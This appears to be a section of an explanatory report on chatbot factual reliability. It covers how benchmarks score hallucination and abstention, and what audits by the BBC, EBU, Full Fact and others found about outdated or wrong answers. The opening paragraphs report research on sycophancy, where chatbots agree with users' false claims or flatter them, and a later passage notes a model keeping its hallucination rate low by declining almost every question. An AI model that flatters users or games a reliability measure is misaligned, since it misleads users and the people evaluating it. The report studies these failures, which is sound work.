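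Training a model only on misleading arguments could teach it that the user is always wrong, so it may be better to train it on valid corrections as well. *Persuasion Dynamics in LLMs* (Tan, Chin and colleagues, 2025) treats gullibility towards misinformation and resistance to valid corrections as two problems that a model has to balance. It tracks how a model's position changes over several turns, under both good and misleading persuasion. A*STAR's *AI’s peer pressure problem in persuasion* (2026) describes the accompanying training method, Holistic DPO, which balances examples of both kinds of persuasion.

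Developers can also change the reward. Sharma and colleagues added an explicit request for truthful answers to the conversations that Claude 2's reward model scored. When they used the scores to choose the best of several answers, they consistently got less sycophantic ones than without the request. An ideal reward model that always recognised the truth would still have done much better. On the hardest misconceptions, the best of 4,096 deliberately sycophantic answers was still sycophantic about 75 per cent of the time with the ordinary reward model, compared with about 25 per cent with the ideal one.

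Stopping a chatbot from agreeing with users' false claims may not stop it from flattering them. Shapira and colleagues found no consistent evidence that removing the 1,000 weights also reduced excessive praise or validation. Jain, Yost and Abdullah (2026), in *Gotta Catch them all*, similarly argue that sycophancy is several related behaviours. They compared three proposed types across 948 situations involving social pressure. A classifier given only the text identified the type 57.8 per cent of the time, whereas the model's internal activity separated the types perfectly from layer 14 onward. OpenAI's planned sycophancy tests would therefore need to cover factual questions and emotional conversations separately.

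To test a chatbot on office holders, a developer could have one user say that Burnham has replaced Starmer and another say that Streeting has. With search on, the chatbot should confirm the first claim and correct the second. With search off and training data from before July 2026, it should tell both users that Starmer may well have left office but that it can't confirm who replaced him.

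## How benchmarks score factual reliability

Testing a chatbot on Burnham and Streeting covers only one fact. To measure how often a model is wrong across many subjects, researchers use a benchmark, a fixed set of questions or tasks with a rule for marking the answers. The marking rule can determine which of two models looks more reliable. The choice of questions matters just as much, because several of the best-known benchmarks are designed to leave out facts that change, such as who is prime minister.

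### Short questions with one answer

In 2024, OpenAI published SimpleQA, the question set that both Kalai and colleagues and Oumi used. *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* (Wei, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) describes how OpenAI built it. A hired trainer wrote each question with a single, indisputable answer and a link to a page that supported it. A second trainer then answered the question without seeing the first answer, and OpenAI kept the question only if the two answers matched. One question asks who received the IEEE Frank Rosenblatt Award in 2010, and the answer is Michio Sugeno.

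The trainers also had to avoid questions whose answers could change. They couldn't ask who Meredith's partner is in *Grey's Anatomy*, but they could ask who it is in season 13. OpenAI didn't let them fix a question by adding "as of 2023". These rules exclude asking who the current prime minister is, so a model could get full marks on SimpleQA and still name Keir Starmer as prime minister in September 2026.

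A grader model compares each answer with the reference answer and marks it correct, incorrect or not attempted. When Wei and colleagues read 300 marked answers, they disagreed with the grader on two. Problems with the questions were more common. A third trainer answered 1,000 questions, and mismatches with the reference answers revealed faults in 2.8 per cent of them. One fault was that two reputable websites give different dates for Richard Nixon's retirement from the Naval Reserve.

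Researchers at Google later cut SimpleQA to 1,000 questions. Haas, Yona and colleagues (2025) found in *SimpleQA Verified* that 119 of the original questions asked about the founding dates of Colombian municipalities. They removed near-duplicates and questions with conflicting sources, and gave many numerical answers an acceptable range. The original grader had marked a model wrong for answering that Edinburgh Castle had 2,111,532 visitors in 2018, when the reference answer was 2,111,578.

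On the new set, GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4 each got 54 per cent of the questions they answered right. But GPT-5 answered 95 per cent of the questions and Claude only 36 per cent, so GPT-5 ranked second of 13 models and Claude seventh. None of the models used search. With search and other tools, scores were nearly perfect, so the benchmark tests stored knowledge and is a poor guide to the reliability of a chatbot that looks things up.

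### Four rates and a net score

A marker who sorts N answers into right (c), partially right (p), wrong (i) and abstained (a) can calculate several rates from the same counts:

accuracy = c/N

error rate = i/N

abstention rate = a/N

hallucination rate = i/(p + i + a)

*AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark from the model-testing company Artificial Analysis, defines the hallucination rate as the share of wrong answers among the questions a model didn't get right. A rate of 80 per cent means that the model gave a wrong answer to 80 per cent of those questions and abstained or gave a partial answer on the rest. It doesn't mean that 80 per cent of all the model's answers are false, because the calculation leaves out the questions it got right.

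The benchmark's main measure is a net score that subtracts wrong answers from right ones:

net score = 100 × (c − i)/N

It runs from −100 to 100, and a model that gets as many wrong as right scores zero. Suppose two models each answer 100 questions, with no partial answers:

| Measure | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 50 | 45 |
| Wrong | 45 | 10 |
| Abstained | 5 | 45 |
| Accuracy | 50% | 45% |
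| Error rate | 45% | 10% |
| Right when it answered | 53% | 82% |
| Hallucination rate | 90% | 18% |
| Net score | 5 | 35 |

Model A is five points ahead on accuracy, but model B is 30 points ahead on the net score. If the penalty for a wrong answer is k points, A scores 50 − 45k and B scores 45 − 10k, so they tie when k is 1/7. B is the better choice for anyone who thinks a false answer does more than a seventh as much harm as a right answer does good. At a penalty of 9 points, which Wei and colleagues use as an example, A scores −355 and B scores −45, so both would score higher by declining every question.

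SimpleQA's usual summary measure is the F-score, the harmonic mean of accuracy and the share of attempted answers that are right. It simplifies to 2c/(N + number attempted), where c is the number of correct answers and N is the number of questions, which gives A 51 per cent and B 58 per cent. The F-score penalises errors a little, but one more guess still raises the expected score whenever its chance of being right is more than half the current F-score. Any guess with a chance above 29 per cent would therefore raise Model B's expected F-score, whereas it would need a chance above 50 per cent to raise the expected net score.

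In 2026, an earlier version of Artificial Analysis's leaderboard ranked OpenAI's GPT-5.5 first for accuracy, at 57 per cent, but third on the net score, at 20. Subtracting the net score from the accuracy gives an error rate of 37 per cent, which implies a hallucination rate of about 86 per cent. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview had the highest net score, at 33.

None of these rates measures calibration directly. Wei and colleagues measured it by asking models to state their confidence as a percentage, and separately by asking the same question 100 times to see how often the most common answer came up. The stated percentages were consistently too high. Answer frequency was a better indicator of accuracy, and for OpenAI's o1-preview it roughly matched the answer's chance of being right.

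### Questions from professional fields

AA-Omniscience started with 6,000 questions on 42 topics in fields such as law, health, business and software. A system built on GPT-5 drafted them from authoritative sources, then revised or removed ambiguous ones. One question asks for the heating value of coal coke in million Btu per short ton. The reference answer is 24.8. An answer of 25 counts as partially right, and 28.0 counts as wrong.

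The models have no search or other tools. They are instructed that admitting they don't know an answer is better than getting it wrong, so the test measures both what a model knows and how well it follows that advice. Only three of the 36 models that Jackson and colleagues tested in 2025 scored above zero, which is the score a model would get by declining every question. The best, Claude Opus 4.1, scored 4.8.

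The hallucination rate is even easier to game. On a later version of the Artificial Analysis leaderboard, MiniCPM5-1B had the lowest rate, 1 per cent, but this tiny model presumably declined to answer almost everything it didn't know. A user who chose a chatbot by this rate alone could end up with one that hardly ever answers.

Larger models tended to answer more questions correctly, but they didn't consistently have lower hallucination rates. Claude Opus 4.1 performed best in law and software, GPT-5.1 in business, and Grok 4 in health.

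### Questions whose answers change

A benchmark has to include changing facts if it is to detect an answer like "Starmer". Wei and colleagues mention one such set, FreshQA, which tests fast-changing knowledge. For British government, a set of this kind could contain four sorts of question:

| Question | What a good answer does |
|---|---|
| Who was prime minister on 1 May 2025? | Names Starmer, whenever someone asks |
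| How many members does the House of Commons have? | Gives a figure that changes rarely |
| Who is the prime minister? | Names whoever holds the office that day |
| Which ministers did Prime Minister Wes Streeting appoint in July 2026? | Corrects the false premise |

Evaluators should report a separate score for each type of question. With 25 questions of each type, a model could correctly answer all 25 about unchanging facts, 20 about slow-changing facts, 5 about fast-changing facts and 5 with false premises. Readers could not tell from its overall score of 55 per cent that it got four in five questions about fast-changing facts wrong.

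The answer key, the list of reference answers, can also go out of date and cause scoring errors. A key written in May 2026 would give Starmer as the current British prime minister. By September, the grader would fail a chatbot that searched and found Burnham, and pass one that relied on old training data. Suppose a benchmark asked who currently holds each of 100 offices, and each office changed hands as often as the British premiership has. Six months after the key was written, a chatbot that named every current holder correctly would score about 74 per cent, while one whose knowledge ended on the day of the key could score 100.

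The usual marking rules also work poorly for answers that state how recent their information is, such as one saying that Starmer was prime minister at the time of the model's latest information and may since have left office. The SimpleQA Verified rules count a hedged answer as wrong if it commits to a wrong name, even if the model advises the user to check for newer information. A grader might therefore mark the Starmer answer wrong, or mark it "not attempted" because it makes no claim about September, and neither mark gives credit for the true and useful information in it.

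### Long answers and their claims

Most chatbot answers contain more than a name. A common way to mark a long answer is to split it into separate claims and check each one against a source. FActScore, a method from 2023, applies this idea to what it calls atomic facts. The basic measure is

claim precision = supported claims / all claims

Suppose that in September 2026 a user asks for a short introduction to British government, and the answer makes ten claims. Eight are true, including that Parliament sits in London and that Labour won the 2024 election. The two false claims are that Keir Starmer is prime minister and that the House of Commons has 600 members (it has 650). Claim precision, the share of claims that are true, is 80 per cent.

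An answer that correctly named Burnham but got two minor figures wrong would get the same score, although most readers would find it much more useful. If the evaluator gave the prime minister's name five points and every other claim one point, the answer naming Starmer would score 8 out of 14 (57 per cent) and the answer naming Burnham would score 12 out of 14 (86 per cent). Any choice of weights, including equal weights, is a matter of judgment.

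Padding also raises the score. If the model added ten true but trivial sentences, precision would rise to 18 out of 20, or 90 per cent, even though the error about Starmer would remain.

An average over many answers also does not show how errors cluster. If 100 answers contain ten claims each and 20 of those 1,000 claims are false, precision is 98 per cent however the false claims are distributed. They could be spread across 20 answers, so that 20 readers in 100 get something false, or fill two answers completely, so that only two readers do.

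Google's FACTS suite is stricter. *The FACTS Leaderboard* (Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues, 2025) combines four tests: recall without search, answers with search, answers from a supplied document, and questions about images. In the document test, a single unsupported claim fails the whole answer, so the ten-claim answer would get no credit. To stop models from passing by writing almost nothing, the graders also fail answers that don't address the user's request, such as a summary of a company's results that says only that the company "faced challenges".

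The image test distinguishes essential facts from minor ones. An answer passes if it covers the essential facts and contradicts neither kind. One model correctly described a mural of the letters A to I but failed because it called the artist's black signature white. Under a rule this strict, getting a signature's colour wrong fails an answer just as naming the wrong prime minister would.

Like the citation checks described earlier, the document test would pass an outdated name copied from an old article.

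FACTS averages its four scores, which hides large differences between models. OpenAI's o3 scored 52.0 overall and Claude Opus 4.5 scored 51.3, but o3 led 57 per cent to 31 on recall without search, and Claude led 62 to 36 on supplied documents. The near-tie would badly mislead a company that wants a chatbot to answer from its own manuals.

### Conversations and samples of real use

Users often ask several questions in a row, and an early mistake can carry over into later answers. *HalluHard* (Fan, Delsad and colleagues, 2026) tests such conversations, starting from 950 questions about legal cases, research, medical guidelines and programming. The model must cite a source for its factual claims. The grading software searches the web, opens the sources, including PDFs, and checks whether they support what the model wrote.

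The best setup, Claude Opus 4.5 with web search, still had a hallucination rate of about 30 per cent. Fan and colleagues count claims without adequate support as hallucinations, so this figure isn't comparable with the rates in AA-Omniscience. It also comes from professional questions that the researchers intended to be difficult.

Developers have records of what people actually ask chatbots, which outside researchers usually lack. Some publish error rates on samples of these questions, or on similar prompts, in a system card, a document released with a new model. CCStartup's *OpenAI says GPT-5 hallucinates less* (2025) reports that GPT-5 made incorrect claims 9.6 per cent of the time, compared with 12.9 per cent for GPT-4o.

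The news site Aigazine summarises figures from a later OpenAI system card, on thousands of prompts designed to resemble real ChatGPT conversations:

| Model | Incorrect claims | Responses with at least one major error |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 Thinking | 1.1% | 7.3% |
| GPT-5.1 Thinking | 1.5% | 8.8% |
| GPT-5.2 Thinking | 0.8% | 5.8% |

For GPT-5.2, the second figure is seven times the first, roughly as expected if a typical response made about seven claims and the errors fell at random. The choice of unit also affects how large an improvement looks. From GPT-5.1 to GPT-5.2, incorrect claims fell by 47 per cent and responses with a major error fell by 34 per cent.

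Such figures mean little on their own. Those for two versions of GPT-5 were 9.6 and 1.1 per cent, but the "Thinking" version reasons before it answers, and the two reports may have used different prompts, graders and search settings. The developer also chooses the sample and marks the answers, and outsiders can't repeat the test. Even so, these samples are probably closer to everyday use than quiz questions about Colombian municipalities.

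### Scores for current models

Artificial Analysis revised its benchmark in October 2026. According to its *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, the new version has 3,000 questions, which each model answers once without tools. The scores below come from *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, except GPT-6 Astra's, which dates from between that model's release on 3 September and the October revision. All models were tested without search.

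| Model and setting | Version | Net score | Accuracy | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Carbon (High) | v1.1, October 2026 | 54 | about 59% | 11% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 (Max) | v1.1, October 2026 | 48 | at most 66% | at most about 53% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 (Max) | v1.1, October 2026 | 46 | 68% | about 69% |
| Gemini 4 Argon (High) | v1.1, October 2026 | at most 46 | at most about 48% | 4% |
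| GPT-6 Astra (high) | original questions, September 2026 | 44 | at most 65% | at most about 60% |

The figures marked "about" follow from the formulas, because the net score is accuracy minus the error rate. Those marked "at most" also use the published top three for each measure. For example, Gemini 4 Argon isn't among the top three on the net score, so its net score is at most 46.

Of these models, Claude Fable 5.1 answers the most questions correctly, but it gives a wrong answer to roughly two-thirds of the rest. Gemini 4 Argon gets fewer right and almost never gives a wrong answer. In a product with web search, Argon's caution may be more useful than Fable's extra knowledge, because a model that recognises a gap in its knowledge can look up the answer. Jackson and colleagues make the same point about cautious models in general. A user without internet access might reasonably prefer Fable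 for a pub quiz and Argon for checking a drug dose.

Astra's score isn't directly comparable with the others. Artificial Analysis removed questions that had become too easy, which it says lowered most models' scores. But Claude Fable 5.1 rose from 43 to 46, so there is no simple way to correct Astra's 44.

The nearest comparable results with search on come from FACTS in December 2025 and cover older relatives of these models. Every model used the same search engine:

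| Model | Right | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 83.8% | 11.8% | 4.4% |
| GPT-5 | 77.7% | 13.2% | 9.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 73.2% | 9.9% | 16.9% |

Gemini 3 Pro ranks first on accuracy and on right answers minus wrong ones. Claude Opus 4.5 overtakes GPT-5 if the penalty for an error is more than about 1.4 points. The questions again exclude changing facts, since three people had to agree that an answer was unlikely to change within five years. Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues acknowledge that FACTS doesn't cover fast-changing information. None of the scores in these two tables therefore measures how often a current model would give an outdated name for the prime minister.

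### Graders that make mistakes

A grader model can check a short answer against a reference fairly easily, but judging a long answer against a document is much harder. Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues compared possible graders with human ratings of 320 answers. The human raters had judged 252 of these to be fully supported and 68 not.

Gemini 2.5 Flash, one of the test's two graders, caught only 33 of the 68 faulty answers. GPT-5, the other, caught 46 but also failed 69 of the 252 good ones. These counts are calculated from the published precision and recall. A grader that passed every answer would have caught no faulty ones, yet it would have agreed with people 79 per cent of the time, compared with 76 per cent for Gemini and 72 per cent for GPT-5. The researchers average the two graders' scores, partly because models tend to favour their own output. Small differences between models on this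 test probably mean little.

A grader also has a training cut-off. This matters less when it has an up-to-date reference answer, because it only has to compare two names. Errors are more likely when it has to rely on stored knowledge. The FACTS image test fails answers that contradict "common knowledge", and a grader trained before July 2026 would have training data that names Starmer as prime minister. If a model correctly identified Burnham as prime minister in a photograph, the grader might mark that as an error. A grader can also accept an outdated claim, as the LLMLagBench grader did with the claim that George Foreman was still alive.

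Giving the grader web access, as HalluHard does, is sensible. But the grader can still rely on an outdated page, just as a chatbot can, so claims about current office holders still need a dated reference or a human check.

### Hard questions and everyday error rates

Benchmark writers often keep only the questions that existing models get wrong. For SimpleQA, trainers could use a question only if at least one of four responses from OpenAI's models was wrong. For the FACTS recall test, researchers kept only questions that five open models had all failed.

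Building a benchmark only from questions that an older model got wrong is useful for comparing strong models, but it greatly exaggerates how often they make mistakes. Suppose an older model gets 50 of 1,000 everyday questions wrong, and a newer one gets 30 of those 50 wrong plus 10 of the other 950. The newer model's error rate is 4 per cent on all 1,000 questions, but it would be 60 per cent on a benchmark containing only the 50 that the older model got wrong.

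The selection can also be unfair to particular models. When Haas and colleagues reduced SimpleQA, they favoured questions that GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude 3.7 Sonnet had all got wrong. GPT-4o scored 3.5 points lower on the new set than on the original, and two later Claude models scored 4.0 and 4.4 points lower, while GPT-5 scored 1.8 points higher. Filtering may not explain all of these changes, but a model can be expected to do worse on questions chosen because it, or a closely related model, got them wrong.

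OpenAI gives a similar warning about its safety tests in the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026). It built the tests around cases that its existing models handled badly, and says the error rates don't represent average use. The same caution should apply to factual benchmarks built this way. Human-rated studies of chatbot products use more ordinary questions and give a better idea of what users see.

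### Questions that leak into training

Anyone can download SimpleQA with its answers, so later models may have been trained on them. A model that has memorised the answers can state those facts correctly, but its score would overstate its accuracy on other questions.

Evaluators can keep some questions private to guard against developers training models on them. FACTS has public and private questions for each test, and Kaggle, a data-science platform owned by Google, runs all the evaluations. Artificial Analysis originally released only a tenth of its questions. When it launched v1.1, it compared 86 models' scores on the public and private questions and found an average difference of 0.2 points, with slightly lower scores on the public questions. If developers had trained on the public questions, their models should have done noticeably better on them.

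Benchmarks also become less useful as models improve, even if the questions never leak. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) finds that tests meant to stay difficult for years now stay difficult for only months. Replacing the easy questions keeps a benchmark useful for ranking the newest models, but the new scores can't be compared with older ones. To find out whether a new model is more reliable than the last, a developer has to run both on the same version of the benchmark, with the same grader and search settings. If any of the answers can change, the answer key also has to have been checked that week.

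## What audits of deployed chatbots have found

An audit tests a chatbot as the public uses it, including its search tool and system prompt, and human reviewers usually judge the answers. Benchmarks usually put fixed questions to the model alone, often with search switched off. Audits can therefore catch errors that depend on the whole product, such as when a chatbot finds an old article and names a former prime minister as the current one.

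However, auditors have less control over the system they are testing. A company can change the model, the prompt or the search engine without telling anyone, so a wrong name that appears one day may be gone the next.

### The BBC's test of December 2024

In December 2024, the BBC asked ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity 100 questions about the news. Tech.co reports that the BBC gave the chatbots access to its website and had its own journalists review the answers. *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), a follow-up study by the European Broadcasting Union, an association of public broadcasters, reports that 51 per cent of the 362 answers evaluated in the BBC's study had at least one significant issue, and 31 per cent had a significant issue with accuracy.

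Two answers presented former office holders as current ones. One named Rishi Sunak as UK prime minister, five months after Keir Starmer replaced him, and the other named Nicola Sturgeon as first minister of Scotland, although she had left office in March 2023. DIGIT attributes both errors to ChatGPT, but press reports differ on whether it made the second.

ChatGPT was running GPT-4o, and the August 2024 version of that model had a stated training cut-off of October 2023. Sunak was still in office then, so his name was the latest in the training data, but Sturgeon had left seven months earlier. If ChatGPT did produce the answer about Sturgeon, newer training data might not have prevented it, because the existing data already covered her departure. Either way, a chatbot with access to the BBC's website could have looked up the right name.

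### Twenty-two broadcasters and one headline figure

The EBU's study was much larger. Working with the BBC, 22 broadcasters in 18 countries and 14 languages tested the free versions of the same four chatbots in late May and early June 2025. They all used 30 core questions that audiences had asked, and could add their own. Journalists rated 2,709 answers to the core questions for accuracy, sourcing, context, the separation of fact from opinion, and editorialising (adding a point of view that the source didn't express).

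The most quoted result is that 45 per cent of answers had at least one significant issue, a figure that combines all five criteria. Sourcing problems were the most common, at 31 per cent, and included answers that gave no source or whose source didn't support the claim. Accuracy problems came second, at 20 per cent. An answer could name the right pope and still count towards the 45 per cent because the page it linked to didn't support it.

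| Chatbot | Any significant issue | Significant sourcing issue |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini | 76% | 72% |
| Copilot | 37% | 15% |
| ChatGPT | 36% | 24% |
| Perplexity | 30% | 15% |

All four chatbots had accuracy problems in between 18 and 22 per cent of responses. Gemini and Copilot were about equally accurate, but someone choosing between them by the headline figure would think Gemini twice as likely to give false information. Without Gemini, the overall headline figure would have been about 34 per cent.

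The 20 per cent of answers with a significant accuracy issue include those with misquotations. Of the 1,053 answers that contained a direct quotation, 12 per cent (about 126, or just under 5 per cent of all answers rated) had a significant problem with it. Some of these will have had other errors too, so between 15 and 20 per cent of all answers had a significant accuracy issue other than misquotation.

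Outdated information was one of the most common accuracy problems. In late May 2025, ChatGPT, Gemini and Copilot each answered "Who is the Pope?" with Francis, who had died on 21 April and whose successor, Leo XIV, was already in office. Copilot's answer even included the date of Francis's death. ChatGPT also described Olaf Scholz as Germany's chancellor and Jens Stoltenberg as NATO's secretary general after both had left office. When the Portuguese broadcaster RTP asked who had won the legislative elections, Copilot gave the 2024 result, although Portugal had voted again a month earlier.

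When asked why NASA astronauts had been stuck in space, Gemini answered that none had been and suggested that the user might be thinking of a science-fiction film. Two astronauts had spent nine months on the International Space Station instead of the planned eight days. Across all 3,113 questions, including those the broadcasters added, the chatbots declined to answer only 17.

The study's design may have made sourcing look worse than it is in everyday use. Each question came with an instruction such as "Use DW sources where possible", which few people would type. When the Finnish broadcaster Yle asked about the Pope, ChatGPT cited the Wikipedia article about Yle. When Radio France asked about Elon Musk, Gemini quoted one of the station's satirical programmes as if it were news. Without the instruction, the chatbots would have been unlikely to use these sources. The journalists who judged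 the answers also work for organisations that compete with chatbots for readers, though errors such as naming the wrong pope are beyond dispute.

The researchers compared the BBC's results from the two rounds to see whether the chatbots had improved. The share of answers with any significant issue fell from 51 to 37 per cent, which is unlikely to be due to chance. The share with accuracy issues fell from 31 to 25 per cent, which could be due to chance. With 362 answers in the first round and 237 in the second, the margin of error on that difference is about seven points either way, even if all the answers are treated as independent. Gemini improved most on accuracy, with the share of its answers that had accuracy issues falling from 46 to 25 per cent, while ChatGPT and Perplexity didn't improve. The BBC also used paid versions of some products in the first round but free versions in the second.

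The EBU (2025) said it was looking for ways to continue the research on a rolling basis. It was still citing the 2025 figures in July 2026, according to Advanced Television's *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* (2026), so it had probably not published a new round by then. All four products have changed a great deal since the test, so I would not quote the 45 per cent as a current rate.

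### Full Fact's ten weeks of daily questions

In a report published in October 2026, the charity Full Fact tested much newer products and checked whether each chatbot gave the same answer from one day to the next. From mid-July, it asked ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini, Grok and DeepSeek the same 22 questions every day for ten weeks, which would give 7,700 answers if none were missing.

The questions ranged from simple facts to contested subjects such as voter ID and support for asylum seekers. Full Fact's team marked the answers by hand, using benchmark answers it had prepared. Besides factuality and timeliness, the criteria were transparency, consistency and civic responsibility. Transparency means citing good sources and admitting uncertainty. Consistency means giving materially the same answer over time and when the question is reworded. Civic responsibility means giving balanced information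 on democratic questions without amplifying misinformation.

Many of the answers were accurate and reliable. None of the chatbots repeated the core misinformation behind some of the more sensitive questions, even though false claims about subjects like asylum support are easy to find online. But chatbots presented old figures as current, or gave a rule from one part of the UK as if it applied in all four nations. They were also inconsistent in how clearly they attributed claims to sources.

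DeepSeek's answer about Starmer on 15 September, which TRT Haber reported, came eight weeks after Burnham took office. Full Fact had started its daily questions at about the time of the handover, when one of the best-supported facts in the models' training data became false. But a single answer doesn't show how often DeepSeek made the mistake, which could have been once in those eight weeks or every time the subject came up.

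Several chatbots gave a rate for asylum support that had been out of date for much longer. They put it at £8.86 a week, which the government had replaced with £9.95 in June 2025, more than a year before the test. In some answers, Gemini and Claude presented the old figure as the current one. Anyone who relied on it would have underestimated the payment by £1.09, or 11 per cent. Far fewer people write about a £1.09 change than about a new prime minister, so pages giving the old rate may outnumber those giving the new one for a long time. I suspect such errors are more common than naming the wrong prime minister, and users are much less likely to notice them.

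When asked on 4 August how many migrants had arrived in small boats in the first half of 2026, Gemini answered 12,210. Full Fact worked out that it had taken the total of 14,526 up to 1 August and subtracted the 2,316 arrivals in July, so its answer included 1 August as well as January to June. This was neither stale recall nor fabrication, since both figures were real and only days old. They were too new to have come from the model's weights, so Gemini must have had access to recent data. Most of the other chatbots gave correct figures.

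### Answers that changed from day to day

Full Fact also asked chatbots when England had last won a major football trophy. On some days, various models correctly gave 2025, when the women's team won the European Championship. On others they gave 2022, when the women's team had also won, but that answer had been out of date since July 2025.

Several things could cause this. The model may pick its words partly at random, search on one day and not the next, or find different pages. The company may also have changed the product between the two answers. Full Fact can't tell from outside which of these happened, though the developers presumably could by checking their logs.

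Asking a chatbot a question once is not enough for an audit. If a chatbot gives an outdated answer on one day in ten, at random, a one-day test would miss the problem 90 per cent of the time, while a 70-day test would miss it less than 0.1 per cent of the time (0.9⁷⁰). A 70-day test would still miss an error that appears on one day in a hundred about half the time. Real errors are probably less random than this, because an old web page that misleads a chatbot today may still be there tomorrow.

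A chatbot can be consistent but wrong. One that named Starmer as prime minister every day in September would be wrong every time, while one that switched between answering 2022 and 2025 to another question would be right some of the time. Correct answers can also change. If someone had asked for the prime minister's name every day in July, the answer should have changed on the 20th. A marker who rewarded sameness would penalise that update, so the consistency score needs a list of the dates on which facts changed.

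Chris Morris, Full Fact's chief executive, said the main problem was that chatbots used the same confident tone whether their answers were correct, outdated or about something that hadn't happened yet. He called on AI companies to make their models check live, authoritative sources for facts that change. OpenAI replied that improving factual accuracy was a main focus and that it was continuing to reduce errors with newer models. A newer model will probably have Burnham's name in its training data, but that alone won't enable it to name his successor.

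### What the companies object to

OpenAI and Google had more specific objections to an earlier trial by Full Fact, which the charity published in August 2026. Starting in February, its reporters asked three Gemini models, ChatGPT and Grok about viral claims just before publishing their own fact checks of them. In five months they recorded 39 major errors, but without a total number of answers, this count can't be turned into an error rate. In one case, ChatGPT, Grok and one Gemini model all accepted a fake picture of a broken Ryanair cabin window as real.

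When the reporters asked again after publication, some models corrected themselves by citing the new fact checks. Grok did so once, but added an outdated claim. Asked whether Starmer had banned Zohran Mamdani, the mayor of New York, from the UK, Grok had first correctly said that he had not, but attributed a false quotation to Mamdani. After the fact check appeared, it dropped the quotation but claimed that Mamdani was not the mayor.

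Full Fact accessed the models through their APIs, the interfaces that software developers use. OpenAI said that this was not the typical ChatGPT experience, and that some prompts had contained links to social media posts instead of the images or videos. Google said that the Gemini models tested were out of date, and that the answers "consistently debunked" the claims when it retested them on the Gemini website.

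The objection about the API is fair, because an API test can leave out the company's system prompt, and with it the current date. Full Fact said it used the API because outsiders can't tell which version of a model people are using in an app. Google's retest is less convincing because it came after Full Fact had contacted the company. By then, Gemini could find Full Fact's articles on many of these claims online, whereas the original questions tested what the models did without them.

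Neither the introduction to the October report nor the project page, Full Fact's *A benchmark for AI to build trust*, specifies whether the daily questions went through apps or APIs. If they went through APIs, the companies could repeat their objection, which would weaken the evidence that ordinary DeepSeek users saw Starmer's name in September. Businesses that build their own chatbots on these models would still have reason to worry.

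### Public services and elections

The Open Data Institute, a British non-profit, tested 11 models on questions about government services, such as "How do I apply for Universal Credit?" Its paper, *The CitizenQuery Benchmark* (2026), describes 22,000 pairs of questions and answers generated from the government website gov.uk. The institute used them to score the models on factuality, wordiness and how often they declined to answer. The test is more a benchmark than an audit, because software wrote the questions and the institute compared models, not the apps that people use.

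Many answers were correct, but quality varied widely, especially on specialised or less common questions. Computer Weekly's *Large language models provide unreliable answers about public services* reports that the models rarely replied that they didn't know something. They also tended to write long answers that went beyond the official information, which made the key facts harder to find and errors more likely.

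Llama 3.1 8B produced the false claim that a parent needs a court order to add an ex-partner's name to a child's birth certificate. Guardian's Allowance is a benefit for people bringing up a child whose parents have died, but GPT-OSS-20B's answer restricted it to guardians of a child who had died. These errors could cost a family money, but both came from small open models. They illustrate the risk of a council building a cheap assistant on such a model, and are much weaker evidence about ChatGPT or Claude.

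The institute also found that smaller models often matched the results of large commercial ones at a lower cost. Elena Simperl, its director of research, advised public services against rushing towards large or expensive models. Judging by average scores, that may be good advice, but a public service also has to consider the worst answers, and the institute warns that high variation undermines trust.

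Forum AI, an American start-up, published a study of ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Grok in May 2026. According to The Straits Times' *Chatbots struggle with news accuracy and sourcing ahead of US midterms*, Forum AI asked more than 3,100 questions about the news. It reported that 90 per cent of answers about elections failed on accuracy, bias or choice of sources. Like the EBU's 45 per cent, this figure combines several kinds of fault. Nearly 36 per cent of all the election answers, and nearly 52 per cent of Grok's, contained at least one factual error.

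Forum AI also found that the most professional-looking answers, with the strongest-looking citations, were the most likely to contain buried factual errors. If that is correct, a reader who trusts an answer because of its polish will be misled more often. But longer, more detailed answers probably look more professional and also contain more claims, so they have more chances to include an error.

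The grader was Forum AI's own model, built with input from experts on foreign affairs and geopolitics. To compare its results with those of human raters, readers would need to know how often the two agreed, particularly on bias, where people themselves disagree. Forum AI also has a commercial interest in the subject. It launched NewsBench, a tool for measuring and improving chatbots' answers, alongside the study, according to Statement's *The Chatbots Reply to Their Critics*. These are good reasons to ask for the data, as Anthropic did, though they don't make the findings wrong. Anthropic added that it trains Claude to be politically even-handed. The other three companies did not comment to The Straits Times.

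### Why the percentages don't form a trend

The six studies differ in almost every part of their design:

| Study | Date | What it tested | Questions | Who judged | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BBC | December 2024 | 4 chatbots | 100 on news | BBC journalists | 51% with a significant issue, 31% on accuracy |
| EBU and BBC | May–June 2025 | 4 chatbots, free versions | 30 core questions on news | Journalists at 22 broadcasters | 45% with a significant issue, 20% on accuracy |
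| Open Data Institute | Published early 2026 | 11 models | 22,000 on public services | Comparison with gov.uk | Many right answers, wide variation |
| Full Fact trial | From February 2026 | 5 models, by API | Viral claims | Fact checkers | 39 major errors in five months |
| Forum AI | Published May 2026 | 4 chatbots | Over 3,100 on news | Its own AI model | 36% of election answers with a factual error |
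| Full Fact daily test | July–September 2026 | 5 chatbots | 22, repeated daily | Fact checkers and data scientists | Often right, sometimes outdated or inconsistent |

These figures do not form a reliable trend because they cover different products and subjects and use different standards for what counts as a fault. The apparent trend depends on which figures are chosen. The sequence 51, 45 and 36 per cent suggests steady progress from 2024 to 2026, while the headline figures of 51, 45 and 90 per cent look like a collapse. The figures for accuracy problems alone, 31, 20 and 36 per cent, suggest that chatbots improved and then got worse.

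A change in an audit's questions could produce a trend by itself. In the EBU study, 48 per cent of answers to "Is Trump starting a trade war?" had a significant issue other than sourcing, compared with 9 per cent of answers to a question about the number of countries hosting the 2026 World Cup. If an auditor used three questions of the easier kind for every one of the harder kind, the combined rate would be about 19 per cent. Reversing the proportions would double it to about 38 per cent, even if the chatbots had not changed.

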